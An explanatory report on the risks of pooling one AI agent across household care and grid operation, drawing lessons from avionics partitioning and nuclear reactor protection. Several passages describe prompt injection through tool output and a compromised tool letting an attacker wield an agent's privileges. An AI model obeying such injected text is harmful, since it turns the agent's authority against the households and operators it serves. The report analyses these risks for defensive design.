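# Risks of one AI agent spanning personal care and critical infrastructure

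## What is shared when one AI agent does both household and infrastructure work

An AI agent is software in which a language model works out the steps toward a goal and carries them out through other programs, such as a web browser, an email account or a company's internal systems. The same general-purpose agent can do very different jobs. For example, a man in his eighties might use one at home to order his groceries, watch the overnight readings from his breathing machine and phone his daughter if the readings stop. A regional grid operator might use the same agent to draft switching plans, which are ordered lists of the breakers to open and close so that a crew can repair a line safely while power flows around it.

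The man and the grid operator are connected only through the agent. We call such a service a pooled agent, meaning one AI agent service whose weights, servers, identity or memory serve functions of different criticality (how much harm follows if a function fails). Engineers use the term mixed-criticality system for any system that runs functions of different criticality on shared hardware or software. Aircraft makers manage this by partitioning, which divides the shared resources so that a fault in one function cannot disturb another.

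### Six things an agent can share

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an agent as a language model plus external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. To see what two customers share, it helps to also consider the computers the agent runs on, the credentials it logs in with, and the company that sells it.

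The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produces. They are stored in a file, and a supplier can run as many copies of it as it likes. Jobs that share weights share the same trained behaviour, even if separate copies handle the grocery order and the switching plan and exchange no data. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of table, it will tend to do so in both jobs, and an update to the file can change both on the same day. Product names are a poor guide to which jobs share weights, because products with different names may run on the same ones. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI began routing the tasks of Dots, its personal agent, among several models to save computing power. Two errands given to the same Dot may therefore run on different weights.

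Serving computers load the model's weights and answer requests. Customers who share them wait in the same queue and lose service in the same outages, and their data may sit on the same hardware at the same time, separated only by software. Meta's personal agent, Muse, has a feature for this called Secure VM (a VM, or virtual machine, is a walled-off computer simulated in software on a larger one). Meta also plans a "Confidential VM" that would prevent even Meta from viewing users' content, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). A large customer can instead have the supplier install the model in the customer's own data centre.

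The two jobs can also share an identity, meaning the account an agent acts under and the passwords, keys and tokens that prove it. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes how Dots can sign in to websites with passwords from ChatGPT's own password manager. If one identity covers both jobs, anyone who steals its key can reach both the grocery account and the operator's planning software. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about keys that organisations leave unchanged or share across several agents. A thief who uses one looks like the trusted agent, and the logs look normal.

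Memory is what the agent keeps between sessions, typically notes, past conversations and files. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed between updates, memory changes with every task. The agent puts pieces of it back into the model's input when they seem relevant. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents this ability to "learn what matters to you" as the attraction of Dots. If both jobs share a memory, a sentence written during one can become input to the other. The operator's outage schedule could leak into a household chat. A note about the household could also influence a switching plan, which would be harder to spot.

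Tools are programs the agent calls to do things such as search the web, send email or make payments. They return text to the model, and the Australian Signals Directorate points out that this text can contain arbitrary instructions. A shared tool that somebody has tampered with can therefore influence every job that calls it.

The supplying company comes last because household and infrastructure work can still share it after a customer has separated everything else. The company sets the update schedule, prices and terms of service for both, and its bankruptcy could disrupt both. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, asks operators to plan for an AI application that becomes unavailable overnight after a market correction (Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*). Suppliers are already beginning to overlap. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid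 defense* (Mak, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman, whose company, OpenAI, sells Dots to households, met executives from Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern and NextEra and discussed using its AI to strengthen their cyber defences.

Household and infrastructure work can share any of these six without sharing the others, so whether the same agent does both rarely has a yes-or-no answer. The definition of a pooled agent counts only weights, servers, identity and memory. It leaves out tools and suppliers because almost any two agents have one in common, but a failure in a shared tool or supplier can still stop both jobs at once.

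### Criticality belongs to the function

How critical a job is depends on the harm its failure could cause, not on whether the customer is a household or a utility. If the agent fails to notice that a breathing machine in a home has stopped, the person using it may die, whereas failing to book a meeting room at the grid operator only inconveniences some engineers, even though the grid is critical infrastructure.

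The harm an error can cause differs just as much between functions inside one utility. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, is adopting Google's AI weather forecasts to predict demand. Its chief financial officer told journalists that a one-degree error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that running short in extreme weather could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power (Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*). The harm she describes is financial, whereas a wrong line in a switching plan can put voltage on a cable that a repair crew is holding.

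The acceptable error rate changes accordingly. OATI, a vendor to the power industry, repeats the observation that 99% accuracy is a triumph in targeted marketing but catastrophic in running a power system. The Chinese city of Hangzhou has 9,517 transmission and distribution lines, so an agent that described 99% of them correctly would be wrong about roughly 95.

Stating the function exactly also matters. Drafting a plan that a dispatcher checks is less critical than sending commands to breakers, at least while the dispatcher actually checks it. The grocery order becomes more critical in the week the man adds his heart medicine to it.

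### Failures, conflicts and attacks

Pooling raises three problems that call for different remedies. Failures can spread from one job to another or affect several jobs at once, the agent's customers may want incompatible things, and an attacker has more places to start from.

Failures that involve both jobs come in two kinds. A propagated failure starts in one function and spreads to another through a connection between them. Suppose a supermarket's website changes, and the shopping task replans and retries thousands of times until the shared servers slow down. The switching plan then arrives late, although nothing was wrong with how it was planned. The Australian Signals Directorate sketches a similar chain. In it, a small flaw makes agents hand tasks back and forth until they strain the system's resources, and the resulting partial failures lead to invented outputs that other agents accept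 as true.

In a common-cause failure, several components fail from one shared cause, even if no fault spreads between them. Suppose an update to the weights makes the model mishandle the hour when the clocks go back. That night the agent misjudges the age of the latest reading from the breathing machine and does not phone the daughter. It also puts the wrong hour on a step in the switching plan. If every connection between the two jobs were cut, the stuck shopping task would no longer delay the plan, but the clock error would still affect both jobs. Separating the functions helps stop failures from spreading, but protecting against a common cause requires components that differ in the part that fails.

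An agent can have a conflict of interest without malfunctioning. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and a pooled agent has several. On the hottest evening of the year, the grid operator wants homes to use less electricity, and the man wants his air conditioner on. An agent working for both could serve one at the other's expense while doing exactly what one of them asked. The supplier has interests too. Сизов reported that Meta intends to keep Muse free for most people and take a percentage of the purchases they make through it, which gives Meta a stake in what the agent buys.

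The failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to the danger from attacks, because an attacker chooses the weakest component and the worst moment. Each tool, data source and memory store gives the attacker another way to reach the agent. In a common technique called prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent obeys it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. With a pooled agent, an attacker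 might compromise a supermarket coupon finder and gain the use of the grid operator's authority.

### How far deployment has got

Personal agents are now a mass product. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and on 2 December extended it to the $20 plan. Forlini reports that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Meta's Muse has spread faster. On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), and CNA reports that these sign-ups took a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). About a quarter of those people use it daily, according to Сизов. Using such an agent with a breathing machine is still an extrapolation, since the tasks in OpenAI's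 evaluation of everyday usefulness include booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists.

The evidence on infrastructure is patchier, partly because "AI" covers both agents and ordinary forecasting software. China has some of the more advanced examples. In July 2026 the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched an AI model that handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading for its 10-gigawatt hydro, wind and solar base in Sichuan. The company told Xinhua that the model cuts one planning workflow from one or two hours to about ten minutes (*China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation*, 2026).

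In Hangzhou, the local grid company has built an "AI dispatcher" that comes close to the switching-plan half of the opening example. When a substation approaches overload, a dispatcher types in the problem, the system proposes a way to reroute supply, and the human dispatchers issue orders based on its plan. 张, 张 and 张 (2026), in *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*, report its use in more than 20 kinds of work and contrast its detailed knowledge of the local network with general-purpose models. It is therefore built for the grid, and no household uses it. Academic proposals are similarly cautious. A team at South China University of Technology suggests starting with specialised agents that assist dispatchers, then extending them across control-room desks, and only later letting agents coordinate dispatch from end to end under human supervision (朱 (2026), in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*).

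American utilities use AI mainly for forecasting, inspection, maintenance priorities and customer service. One of them, Santee Cooper, is using Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform for financial forecasting and also plans to have agents carry out multi-step processes, though it declined to tell Utility Dive which ones. Lee writes that some operators are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, and in the same document they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks.

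The closest example of a deployment that spans both sides is in South Korea, where the internet company Naver runs CareCall, a service that phones older people who live alone. The Asia Business Daily's *Giving Medicine and Shopping Together... 'HyperCLOVA' Penetrating Daily Life* describes a woman with limited mobility who is asked in her weekly call whether she has taken her medicine. The voice runs on HyperCLOVA, Naver's language model, and Naver has since arranged to bring the service to the Japanese city of Izumo. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs nuclear plants, contracted for a platform based on the later HyperCLOVA X (The Asia Business Daily, *Naver Cloud Signs Contract to Build AI Platform*). On 24 November 2026, Naver's cloud division signed a further agreement under which the nuclear company's staff will build and use their own AI agents (이, 2026, *네이버클라우드·한수원, 원전 AX 협력...직접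 AI 에이전트 만든다*).

The two services have little in common beyond their supplier and model family. Their weights probably differ, because the nuclear contract provides for training HyperCLOVA X on more than 40 years of plant operating data. They also run on separate servers. Naver installs the nuclear system on a closed network inside the nuclear company's own data centre, which makes a shared memory or login with CareCall very unlikely. This is not a pooled agent by the definition above. The nuclear company's staff also build agents for their own work, which is quite different from having an agent run a reactor.

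As of early December 2026, no single agent is publicly known to do both jobs. That is weak evidence that none exists. New York's utility regulator opened an inquiry in September because the extent of AI use in the state's utilities "remains unclear", Utility Dive reported. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. If one agent does come to do both jobs, it may be through an ordinary office subscription. OpenAI markets Dots for home and for work, and enables them by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. A utility on that plan would have the household product on its staff's computers unless someone turned it off.

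## How aircraft computers run critical and minor functions side by side

Aircraft have run critical and minor functions on shared computers since the 1990s, and regulators certify these systems for passenger flight. On the Boeing 787, one computing platform hosts cabin services as well as fuel and flight-control functions. This is the strongest precedent for safe sharing, and it is useful to compare with a pooled agent because aviation engineers have documented the requirements a shared computer must meet and how to show that it meets them.

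### From separate computers to shared ones

In older airliners, each function had its own computer, a design engineers call a federated architecture. The autopilot and the autothrottle (which sets engine thrust) ran on separate computers that exchanged little more than sensor readings and control data. A fault in one function is unlikely to reach another because they share so little, which Rushby (1999) describes as the design's great advantage in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

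Giving each function its own computer took a lot of hardware. Critical functions also needed backup copies, so a large airliner could carry as many as 50 processors, all of which added weight, drew power and needed cooling and maintenance. Functions couldn't share spares, so one failed processor could keep the aircraft on the ground even when other boxes had working ones. Integrated modular avionics (IMA) replaces the separate boxes with a common set of computing modules that run many functions and can stand in for one another.

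Separation also created a safety problem. Thrust and pitch both affect an aircraft's speed and path, but the autothrottle controlled thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, so each system kept disrupting the other, especially in turbulence. Manufacturers added modes to compensate, and Rushby links the resulting complexity to pilots' confusion about what the automation was doing, a factor in fatal crashes.

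But when functions share a computer, a faulty one can monopolise the processor, overwrite another function's memory or send commands to equipment that isn't its own. Rushby, for example, traces the loss of the Soviet probe Phobos 1 to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

### Separate memory and fixed slots

IMA deals with this danger by giving each application a partition with its own memory and its own time slots on the processor. The usual standard is ARINC 653, which dates from 1996 and defines the interface between an aircraft's operating system and the applications it runs.

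Space partitioning relies on the memory management unit, hardware that checks every memory address a program uses. The kernel, a small core of the operating system, loads the unit with a table of the addresses that belong to the running partition. If the program tries to write anywhere else, the hardware blocks the write. The same mechanism can protect devices, since most processors address a device's controls as if they were memory. Partitions exchange data through ports, and engineers fix in advance which port connects to which.

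Time partitioning works like a railway timetable. The kernel runs through a fixed list of windows, then starts again from the top. Here is an invented schedule that repeats every 100 milliseconds (ms):

| Window | Function | Processor time it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | Pitch control (critical) | at most 16 ms |
| 20–45 ms | Maintenance log (minor) | normally 15 ms |
| 50–70 ms | Pitch control (critical) | at most 16 ms |
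| 70–95 ms | Cabin display (minor) | normally 20 ms |

Pitch control must send a command to the tail surfaces by the end of each of its windows. Suppose that 30 ms into the cycle, a bug makes the maintenance log loop forever. The kernel set a timer when the log's window opened, and when it goes off at 45 ms, the kernel takes back the processor. Pitch control starts at 50 ms as scheduled and finishes by 66 ms, 4 ms before its deadline. The log's next window opens at 120 ms, when the kernel can restart it from a clean state. If the log loops again, it uses up only its own window. On a computer that let each job run until it finished, the log would have kept the processor and pitch control would never have run again.

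The timer alone is not quite enough. If the log locked a shared storage device just before it began to loop, any function that needed the device would still be waiting. Rushby therefore recommends that partitions never share a device directly. A separate partition should own the device and handle requests so that one client can't affect the service another receives.

Fixed windows also waste capacity. Pitch control reserves 40 ms of every 100 ms and uses at most 32 ms, and the log cannot use the rest even when its own window is too short. *Providing spatial isolation for Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Tinto and Vardanega, 2024) identifies this waste as the main drawback of partitioning, since engineers add a cautious margin to every budget.

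### Rushby's test for a shared machine

The test for whether partitions isolate their contents comes from computer security. Secure systems around 1980 relied on a central kernel that imposed one security policy on everything, but ordinary jobs kept needing exemptions. For example, a program that queued documents for the printer had to break the rules to delete files after printing them. The exempt programs were hard to verify, and they undermined the proof that the kernel was secure.

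In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) proposed designing a system as if each component ran on its own computer, with wires only between components that had a reason to communicate. A small program, which he called a separation kernel, would then recreate this arrangement inside a single machine. If each component's environment is indistinguishable from that of a separate computer, the shared machine keeps the security properties of the physically separate system.

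His main example is a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they reach a network. One component handles the readable text and another handles the network. Text may pass between them through the encryption unit, and routing information may pass through a filter that checks it for hidden text. Because the two components are supposed to communicate, the designer can't prove that they are completely isolated, and instead needs to prove that these are the only two routes between them.

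Rushby proposes cutting the permitted wires between two components and checking whether anything still connects them. In software, a wire is a piece of memory that one component writes and the other reads. The verifier replaces this memory with two unconnected copies, one for each component. If the components are then completely isolated, the original memory was the only channel between them.

The working kernel he described took up about 5,000 words of memory on a PDP-11 minicomputer. It did no scheduling, so each component ran until it handed over control. The looping maintenance log would therefore have frozen that machine. Rushby counted this as a reliability problem, not a security one. His 1999 report addresses it by requiring that neither the behaviour nor the performance of software in one partition depend on the software in the others. This also means a supplier can test a function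 with the other partitions empty and expect the same results once they are full.

Even a perfect partition only stops failures from spreading between functions. If the processor fails, every function on it stops. This is a common-cause failure, and the remedy is to run copies on other processors. The nuclear industry goes further and keeps its reactor protection equipment physically separate.

### Who has to prove the isolation

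Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, everything on a shared platform must meet the requirements for the most critical function there, unless the developer shows that the functions are independent in both space and time. Engineers call this property freedom from interference, meaning it has been demonstrated that a less critical function cannot make a more critical one fail. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot controllers, describes it as a fundamental requirement of both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars.

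Rushby derives the same rule for aircraft. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could do. A malfunction at level A could destroy the aircraft, while one at level D is at worst an inconvenience. If a level D function could bring down a level A function, the evidence for the level A function would be no stronger than the evidence for the level D one. So a passenger map that shared the autopilot's processor without partitioning would have to meet level A. With partitioning, the map can stay at level D, but the partitioning mechanism has to meet level A.

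The rule can improve safety as well as reduce cost. Without partitions, all the software in an autopilot has to meet level A, which discourages engineers from adding useful extras such as continuous self-tests.

Rushby advises against letting two functions share a processor without a partition, even if both are level A. Showing that a program does its job is much easier than showing that it never does anything else, and the evidence for each function may predate the decision to run them on the same processor.

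Many companies supply parts of an IMA system. DO-297, a guidance document that the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2005, sets out who is responsible for what. Platform and module suppliers provide the shared computers and the evidence that their partitioning works. Application suppliers develop the functions that run in the partitions and show that each stays within its allotted memory and time. The system integrator combines these parts and is responsible for the whole system, including the timetable and the list of connections. The certification applicant presents the evidence to the certification authority, and a maintenance organisation keeps the aircraft in the approved configuration.

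Rapita Systems, which works on verifying avionics software, quotes a warning that compliance with the interface standard, ARINC 653, does not assure robust partitioning. The standard defines what the partitions should do, but the supplier still has to prove that a particular computer does it.

### How long a slot should be

The invented timetable gave pitch control "at most 16 ms", but in practice such a maximum is hard to determine. A program's running time depends on its inputs and the state of the hardware, and testing may miss the slowest case. Engineers therefore use an estimate that they trust to be higher than the true maximum.

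Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, started from the conjecture that the estimate of a task's longest running time grows with the confidence required. The longest time seen in ordinary tests may be enough for a minor task, but for a critical one engineers might trace the code and count processor instructions, which gives a larger number. Vestal's model therefore gives each task several time budgets, one for each level of assurance. To check whether a task will meet its deadline, the engineer uses the budgets for that task's level, both for the task itself and for every task that might delay it.

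In the paper's two-task example, a critical task needs 1 ms of processor time every 4 ms, and a less critical task runs every 2 ms. The less critical task has a budget of 1 ms per run at its own level of assurance, but at the critical task's level, engineers can vouch only that it needs no more than 2 ms. The traditional rule gives priority to the task with the shorter deadline, which is the less critical one. By the higher level's estimate, that task could use all the processor time and leave none for the critical task. If the critical task goes first, it finishes after 1 ms. The less critical task then finishes at 2 ms, exactly on its deadline, as long as it stays within the 1 ms budget accepted at its own level.

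Vestal tried the method on data from three Honeywell avionics systems, whose budgets averaged 21.4%, 71.5% and 33.9% above the longest running times seen in testing. The new analysis, combined in two cases with slicing long critical tasks into shorter pieces, increased the guaranteed workload by 11%, 42% and 59% respectively. Vestal calls these results suggestive, not conclusive, because nobody had collected the data with several assurance levels in mind. The figures for the first system also don't show margins rising with criticality. Level A tasks had margins of about 15% to 19%, while level D tasks ranged from zero to 48%.

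Adaptive Mixed Criticality, a scheme developed after Vestal's paper, added the step of dropping minor tasks when a critical one runs longer than planned. *Enhancing Adaptive Mixed-Criticality Scheduling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mendes, Souto and Diniz, 2024) describes the scheme. Suppose pitch control almost always finishes in 12 ms but has a high-assurance budget of 16 ms. In normal operation, the scheduler plans for 12 ms and lets minor tasks use the rest. If pitch control is still running after 12 ms, the scheduler cancels the minor jobs and runs only critical tasks until the processor is idle, then returns to normal operation.

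This uses the processor more fully than fixed windows do, but a task of low criticality may still be important. The elderly man's grocery order, for example, is a minor function, but he needs the food. Davis and Bate (2022) report in *Mixed Criticality on Multi-cores Accounting for Resource Stress and Resource Sensitivity* that researchers disagree about dropping minor tasks, and that some argue it conflicts with industrial practice and standards. The protection is also incomplete, because most of this research covers only processor time. Tinto and Vardanega argue that without separate memory, this approach cannot replace partitioning in safety-critical industries.

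Mendes and colleagues tried to reduce cancellations by training a small neural network to adjust the budgets while the system runs. In simulations of car software, the network cut overruns by at least half. The network only proposes budgets, and a fixed set of inequalities rules out any proposal that might make a critical task miss its deadline, so the guarantee that critical tasks finish on time doesn't depend on the network being right.

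### Where neighbours still slow each other down

The timetable is designed for one function running at a time, but a modern chip has several processor cores, which run different functions simultaneously. These functions have separate memory regions, but they reach them over the same connections and often share a cache, a small fast store for recently used data. One function can slow another by pushing its data out of the cache or delaying its access to memory. This can make pitch control run late even if no other function enters its memory region or takes its time slot. If its 16 ms of work takes 30% longer, it needs 20.8 ms and runs past the end of its window.

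Davis and Bate show how to allow for this. For each task and each shared resource, they measure the task's sensitivity, which is the most that any one neighbour could slow it down. They also measure its stress, the most it could slow a neighbour down. The delay one task inflicts on another cannot exceed the smaller of the victim's sensitivity and the neighbour's stress. If the neighbours are unknown, the engineer assumes the worst about every other core. For a task that takes time *C* when running alone on a chip with *m* cores, the budget is then

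*C* + (*m* − 1) × *X*,

where *X* is the task's sensitivity, added up over all the shared resources. If pitch control needs 16 ms alone and any one neighbour can cost it 1 ms, four cores require a budget of 19 ms, which still fits the 20 ms window. Eight cores require 23 ms, which does not. The protection is real, but it uses up much of the capacity that the extra cores were supposed to provide.

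Separating the cores' resources more strictly also helps. Yen and colleagues measured the timing of a robot arm controller that should act every millisecond, on a four-core chip that was also processing camera data. Without partitions, the worst timing error was 321.5 microseconds, and 2.04% of cycles were off by more than 50 microseconds. Giving the controller dedicated cores and memory cut the worst error to 32.8 microseconds. The measurements cover only ten-minute runs of one kind of workload.

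An international group of certification specialists published a position paper on multicore processors in 2014 and revised it in 2016 as CAST-32A. It sets ten objectives for software at levels A and B and six for level C. Applicants have to identify the channels through which cores can interfere with each other and verify that they have controlled them. They can test this by running programs designed to heavily load a shared resource while the critical function is working. The first mixed-criticality multicore avionics system received certification in 2021. European regulators replaced CAST-32A with formal guidance, AMC 20-193, in January 2022, and the FAA followed with the nearly identical AC 20-193 two years later.

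Accelerators, specialised chips that speed up work such as machine learning, make the problem harder because they move large amounts of data to and from memory without going through the main processor. Rushby's 1981 kernel banned such transfers, but that is no longer an option for a car that has to interpret camera images as it drives. Benz (2026), in *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy*, found that accelerator traffic slowed time-critical tasks on a shared automotive chip, and designed an addition to the chip's internal connections that restored their performance. Data-centre servers that run language models also have contention problems.

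### What the method needs to know in advance

All these guarantees depend on what engineers establish before the aircraft flies. Baruah and Guo (2013), in *Mixed Criticality Scheduling upon Varying Speed Processors*, note that designers can give tight limits on worst-case behaviour if they have a specification of the workload and a highly predictable processor. The Ravenscar profile, a restricted form of the Ada programming language that Tinto and Vardanega use, helps software meet these conditions by requiring every task to exist before the program starts and to have a known memory size. Yen and colleagues point out that scheduling methods in Vestal's tradition "assume a priori task knowledge", whereas the people who install robots keep changing safety-relevant settings after delivery.

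A language model fits some of this well. Its weights have a fixed size and its input has a maximum length. Nobody knows beforehand how much text it will produce or how many times an agent will call a tool, but an operator can cap both, and a timer can cut the agent off just as it cut off the maintenance log. The cutoff protects the other functions sharing the computer, but it can leave whoever was waiting for the answer with an incomplete switching plan, which may be worse than having no plan.

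A grid operator can specify the rules for a valid switching plan, but engineers cannot inspect an AI model's billions of weights and prove that it will always follow them. This matters less if the model does only minor work, because partitioning is meant to contain software that nobody has proved correct. If the model does critical work, a partition can keep other programs from disturbing it but cannot make its answers right. Checking each answer separately can help, as with the neural network that proposed time budgets, provided someone can write a check that catches every dangerous answer.

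Of the aircraft safeguards, known interfaces are the least suited to AI agents. Aircraft engineers list every connection in advance, and the receiving program treats its input as data in an agreed format. A faulty temperature reading may cause an autopilot to make an error, but it can't change the autopilot's task. An approved connection that brings weather reports to a language model can also bring a prompt injection that can change the model's task.

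Two copies of a model can run in separate partitions and pass Rushby's cutting test even if both read the same weights, because neither copy writes to them. They would still share any defects in those weights. But if one copy handles both the groceries and the switching plan in the same conversation, any text about one job can influence what the model writes about the other. A memory management unit, which keeps programs separate, cannot prevent this within a single prompt.

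## Why reactor protection is kept apart from reactor control

Aircraft makers let critical and minor functions share a processor, but the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency usually has its own sensors, cables, power supplies and computers.

A reactor's protection system is separate from its control system, which runs the plant from minute to minute by adjusting pumps, valves and control rods. The protection system compares measurements such as pressure and water level with fixed limits, and it may go months without acting. If a measurement crosses its limit, the protection system triggers a scram, a rapid shutdown in which the control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction. The protection system also starts emergency equipment such as the pumps that cool the core.

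### How one fault can cause an emergency and hide it

If the control and protection systems share a sensor, one fault can cause an emergency and also disable the response to it. Suppose both use the same sensor to measure the water level in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor boils water to drive the turbine. If the sensor sticks at a high reading, the control system cuts the flow of water, and the real level falls until the reactor should shut down. The protection system does nothing, because the sensor still shows plenty of water.

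Plants measure each important quantity through several channels, each with its own sensor and electronics. Voting logic combines the results, for example triggering an emergency shutdown (scram) when at least two of four channels report a low level. Draft guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Highly Integrated Control Rooms*, lets a plant count channels as backups for one another only if they have separate power supplies.

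With four channels, the control system can safely use one of them. If the stuck sensor belongs to channel 1, channels 2, 3 and 4 still detect the falling level. Even if channel 2 is also broken, channels 3 and 4 supply the two votes. With only three channels, the same two faults would leave a single vote, and the reactor would keep running.

### What the rules require

The US *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* set minimum requirements, and Criterion 24 covers the stuck sensor. According to CustomsMobile's copy, if a control component fails, or a component shared by the control and protection systems fails or is out of service, what remains must still meet all of the protection system's requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. Connections between the two systems must be limited enough that they do not significantly impair safety.

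Under Criterion 22, events that could affect several protection channels at once, such as earthquakes, accidents and maintenance, must not cause the loss of the protection function, unless the designer can justify the design on some other basis. Designers must also use diverse equipment or operating principles "to the extent practical".

Under the criteria, several failures caused by one occurrence count as a single failure, and Criterion 21 requires that no single failure disable protection. If a fire burns through two cables, the system must still work with both lost. Under Criterion 23, the system should also fail into a safe state, for example when it loses power. An agent watching a breathing machine could follow the same principle if a separate timer phoned the daughter whenever the agent stopped reporting.

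More detailed requirements come from IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The NRC requires its 1991 edition for applications filed since May 1999. In a letter to Congress, NRC (2007) chairman Dale Klein summarised the central rule: credible failures in other systems, and the actions that follow from them, must not prevent safety systems from doing their job. This calls for three kinds of independence:

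- **Physical:** distance or barriers separate the equipment, so that one fire or flood cannot reach all of it.
- **Electrical:** isolation devices stop a short circuit in a control panel from sending a surge into the protection system. IEEE 603 treats these devices as part of the safety system, so they have to meet its standards.
- **Communication:** the protection computer never has to wait for an outside message before it can act, and no outside message can stop it from acting.

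IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants such as refineries, gives designers the same choice that IEC 61508 offers for shared computers. A control system that does not meet the safety standard must be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. If one system does both jobs, every part that could interfere with a safety function must meet the safety requirements. If a device's failure could both create a hazard and disable the response to it, the control and safety systems may share that device only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

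### Browns Ferry, August 2006

At 11:05 a.m. on 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps stopped at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama while it was running at full power, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 21, 2006* (2006). These pumps push water through the core of a boiling-water reactor. They were not part of the protection system, and the NRC classed them as unrelated to safety.

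Losing both pumps left the reactor with high power and low flow, a condition in which it can become unstable. The operators followed plant procedures and triggered a scram by hand. Power was at 40% by then, according to Klein's letter, probably because power in a boiling-water reactor falls when less water flows through the core. All the control rods went in, the safety systems worked as designed, and the neighboring Unit 2 stayed at full power.

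According to NRC's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007), investigators found that the pumps' speed controllers had stopped responding. A controller for the condensate demineralizer, which purifies water on its way back to the reactor, had failed at the same time, despite having a built-in duplicate. All these controllers were on the same Ethernet network, and the plant's owner concluded that excessive traffic on it had made the pump controllers malfunction.

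On a basic network of this kind, a broadcast message goes to every device, and each device has to take time to check whether the message matters to it. A controller that falls behind may respond late to real commands or lock up. The network at Browns Ferry could carry 10 megabits a second, enough for nearly 15,000 of the smallest Ethernet messages. Plant staff tested the pump controllers and confirmed that the existing network could carry enough traffic to make them fail.

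Nobody established where the traffic came from. The Register (2007) reported that the demineralizer's controller appeared to have flooded the network, but according to the NRC's notice, the controller's vendor thought its failure was more likely a result of the flood. If the controller did start the flood, this was a propagated failure, in which a fault in water-treatment equipment stopped the pumps. If the traffic came from elsewhere, it was a common-cause failure that disabled the pump controllers and the demineralizer together. Klein's letter ruled out an outside attack, citing the lack of remote access and the way the components had failed.

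The plant disconnected the pump controllers on Units 2 and 3 from the network, and its corrective actions included firewalls to limit traffic to vulnerable devices. Neither measure depended on knowing which device was at fault. Separation in general can protect against causes that nobody has identified.

Browns Ferry is good evidence that a minor network can affect important equipment. The recirculation pumps were not safety equipment, but losing them forced a shutdown and, in the NRC's words, "unnecessarily challenged the plant safety systems". The incident is weaker evidence that the network could also have affected the protection system, because that system is designed to deal with events like this one. The General Design Criteria list a loss of power to all recirculation pumps among the events to expect at least once in a plant's life.

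### How much a shared cause weakens a backup

The beta-factor model estimates how much protection a backup channel gives when some causes of failure affect both channels. Suppose that either of two channels can shut down the reactor alone, and that each fails to respond in an emergency with probability *q*. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of a channel's failures that come from causes shared with the other channel. A channel then fails from a shared cause with probability *βq*, and from a cause that affects only that channel with probability (1 − *β*)*q*.

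Both channels can fail in two ways. A shared cause disables them together, with probability *βq*, or each happens to fail for its own reasons, with probability ((1 − *β*)*q*)². When these probabilities are small, the chance of losing both channels is close to the sum:

*P* = *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

If *q* is 0.01 and the channels are completely independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 emergencies. If *β* is 0.1, the probability is 0.001 from shared causes plus 0.000081 from independent failures, or about 0.00108. That is roughly eleven times as high, even though 90% of each channel's failures are still independent of the other channel. Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the double failures.

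Adding a third channel helps much less than reducing *β*:

| Beta factor | Probability that two channels both fail | Probability that three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.00020 | 0.00010 |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 0.00100 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With a beta factor of 0.1, adding a third channel reduces the risk by only about 7%. Keeping two channels but cutting the beta factor to 0.01 reduces it by more than 80%. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. But a badly calibrated instrument might affect only two channels out of four, and more detailed models assign separate probabilities to these partial failures.

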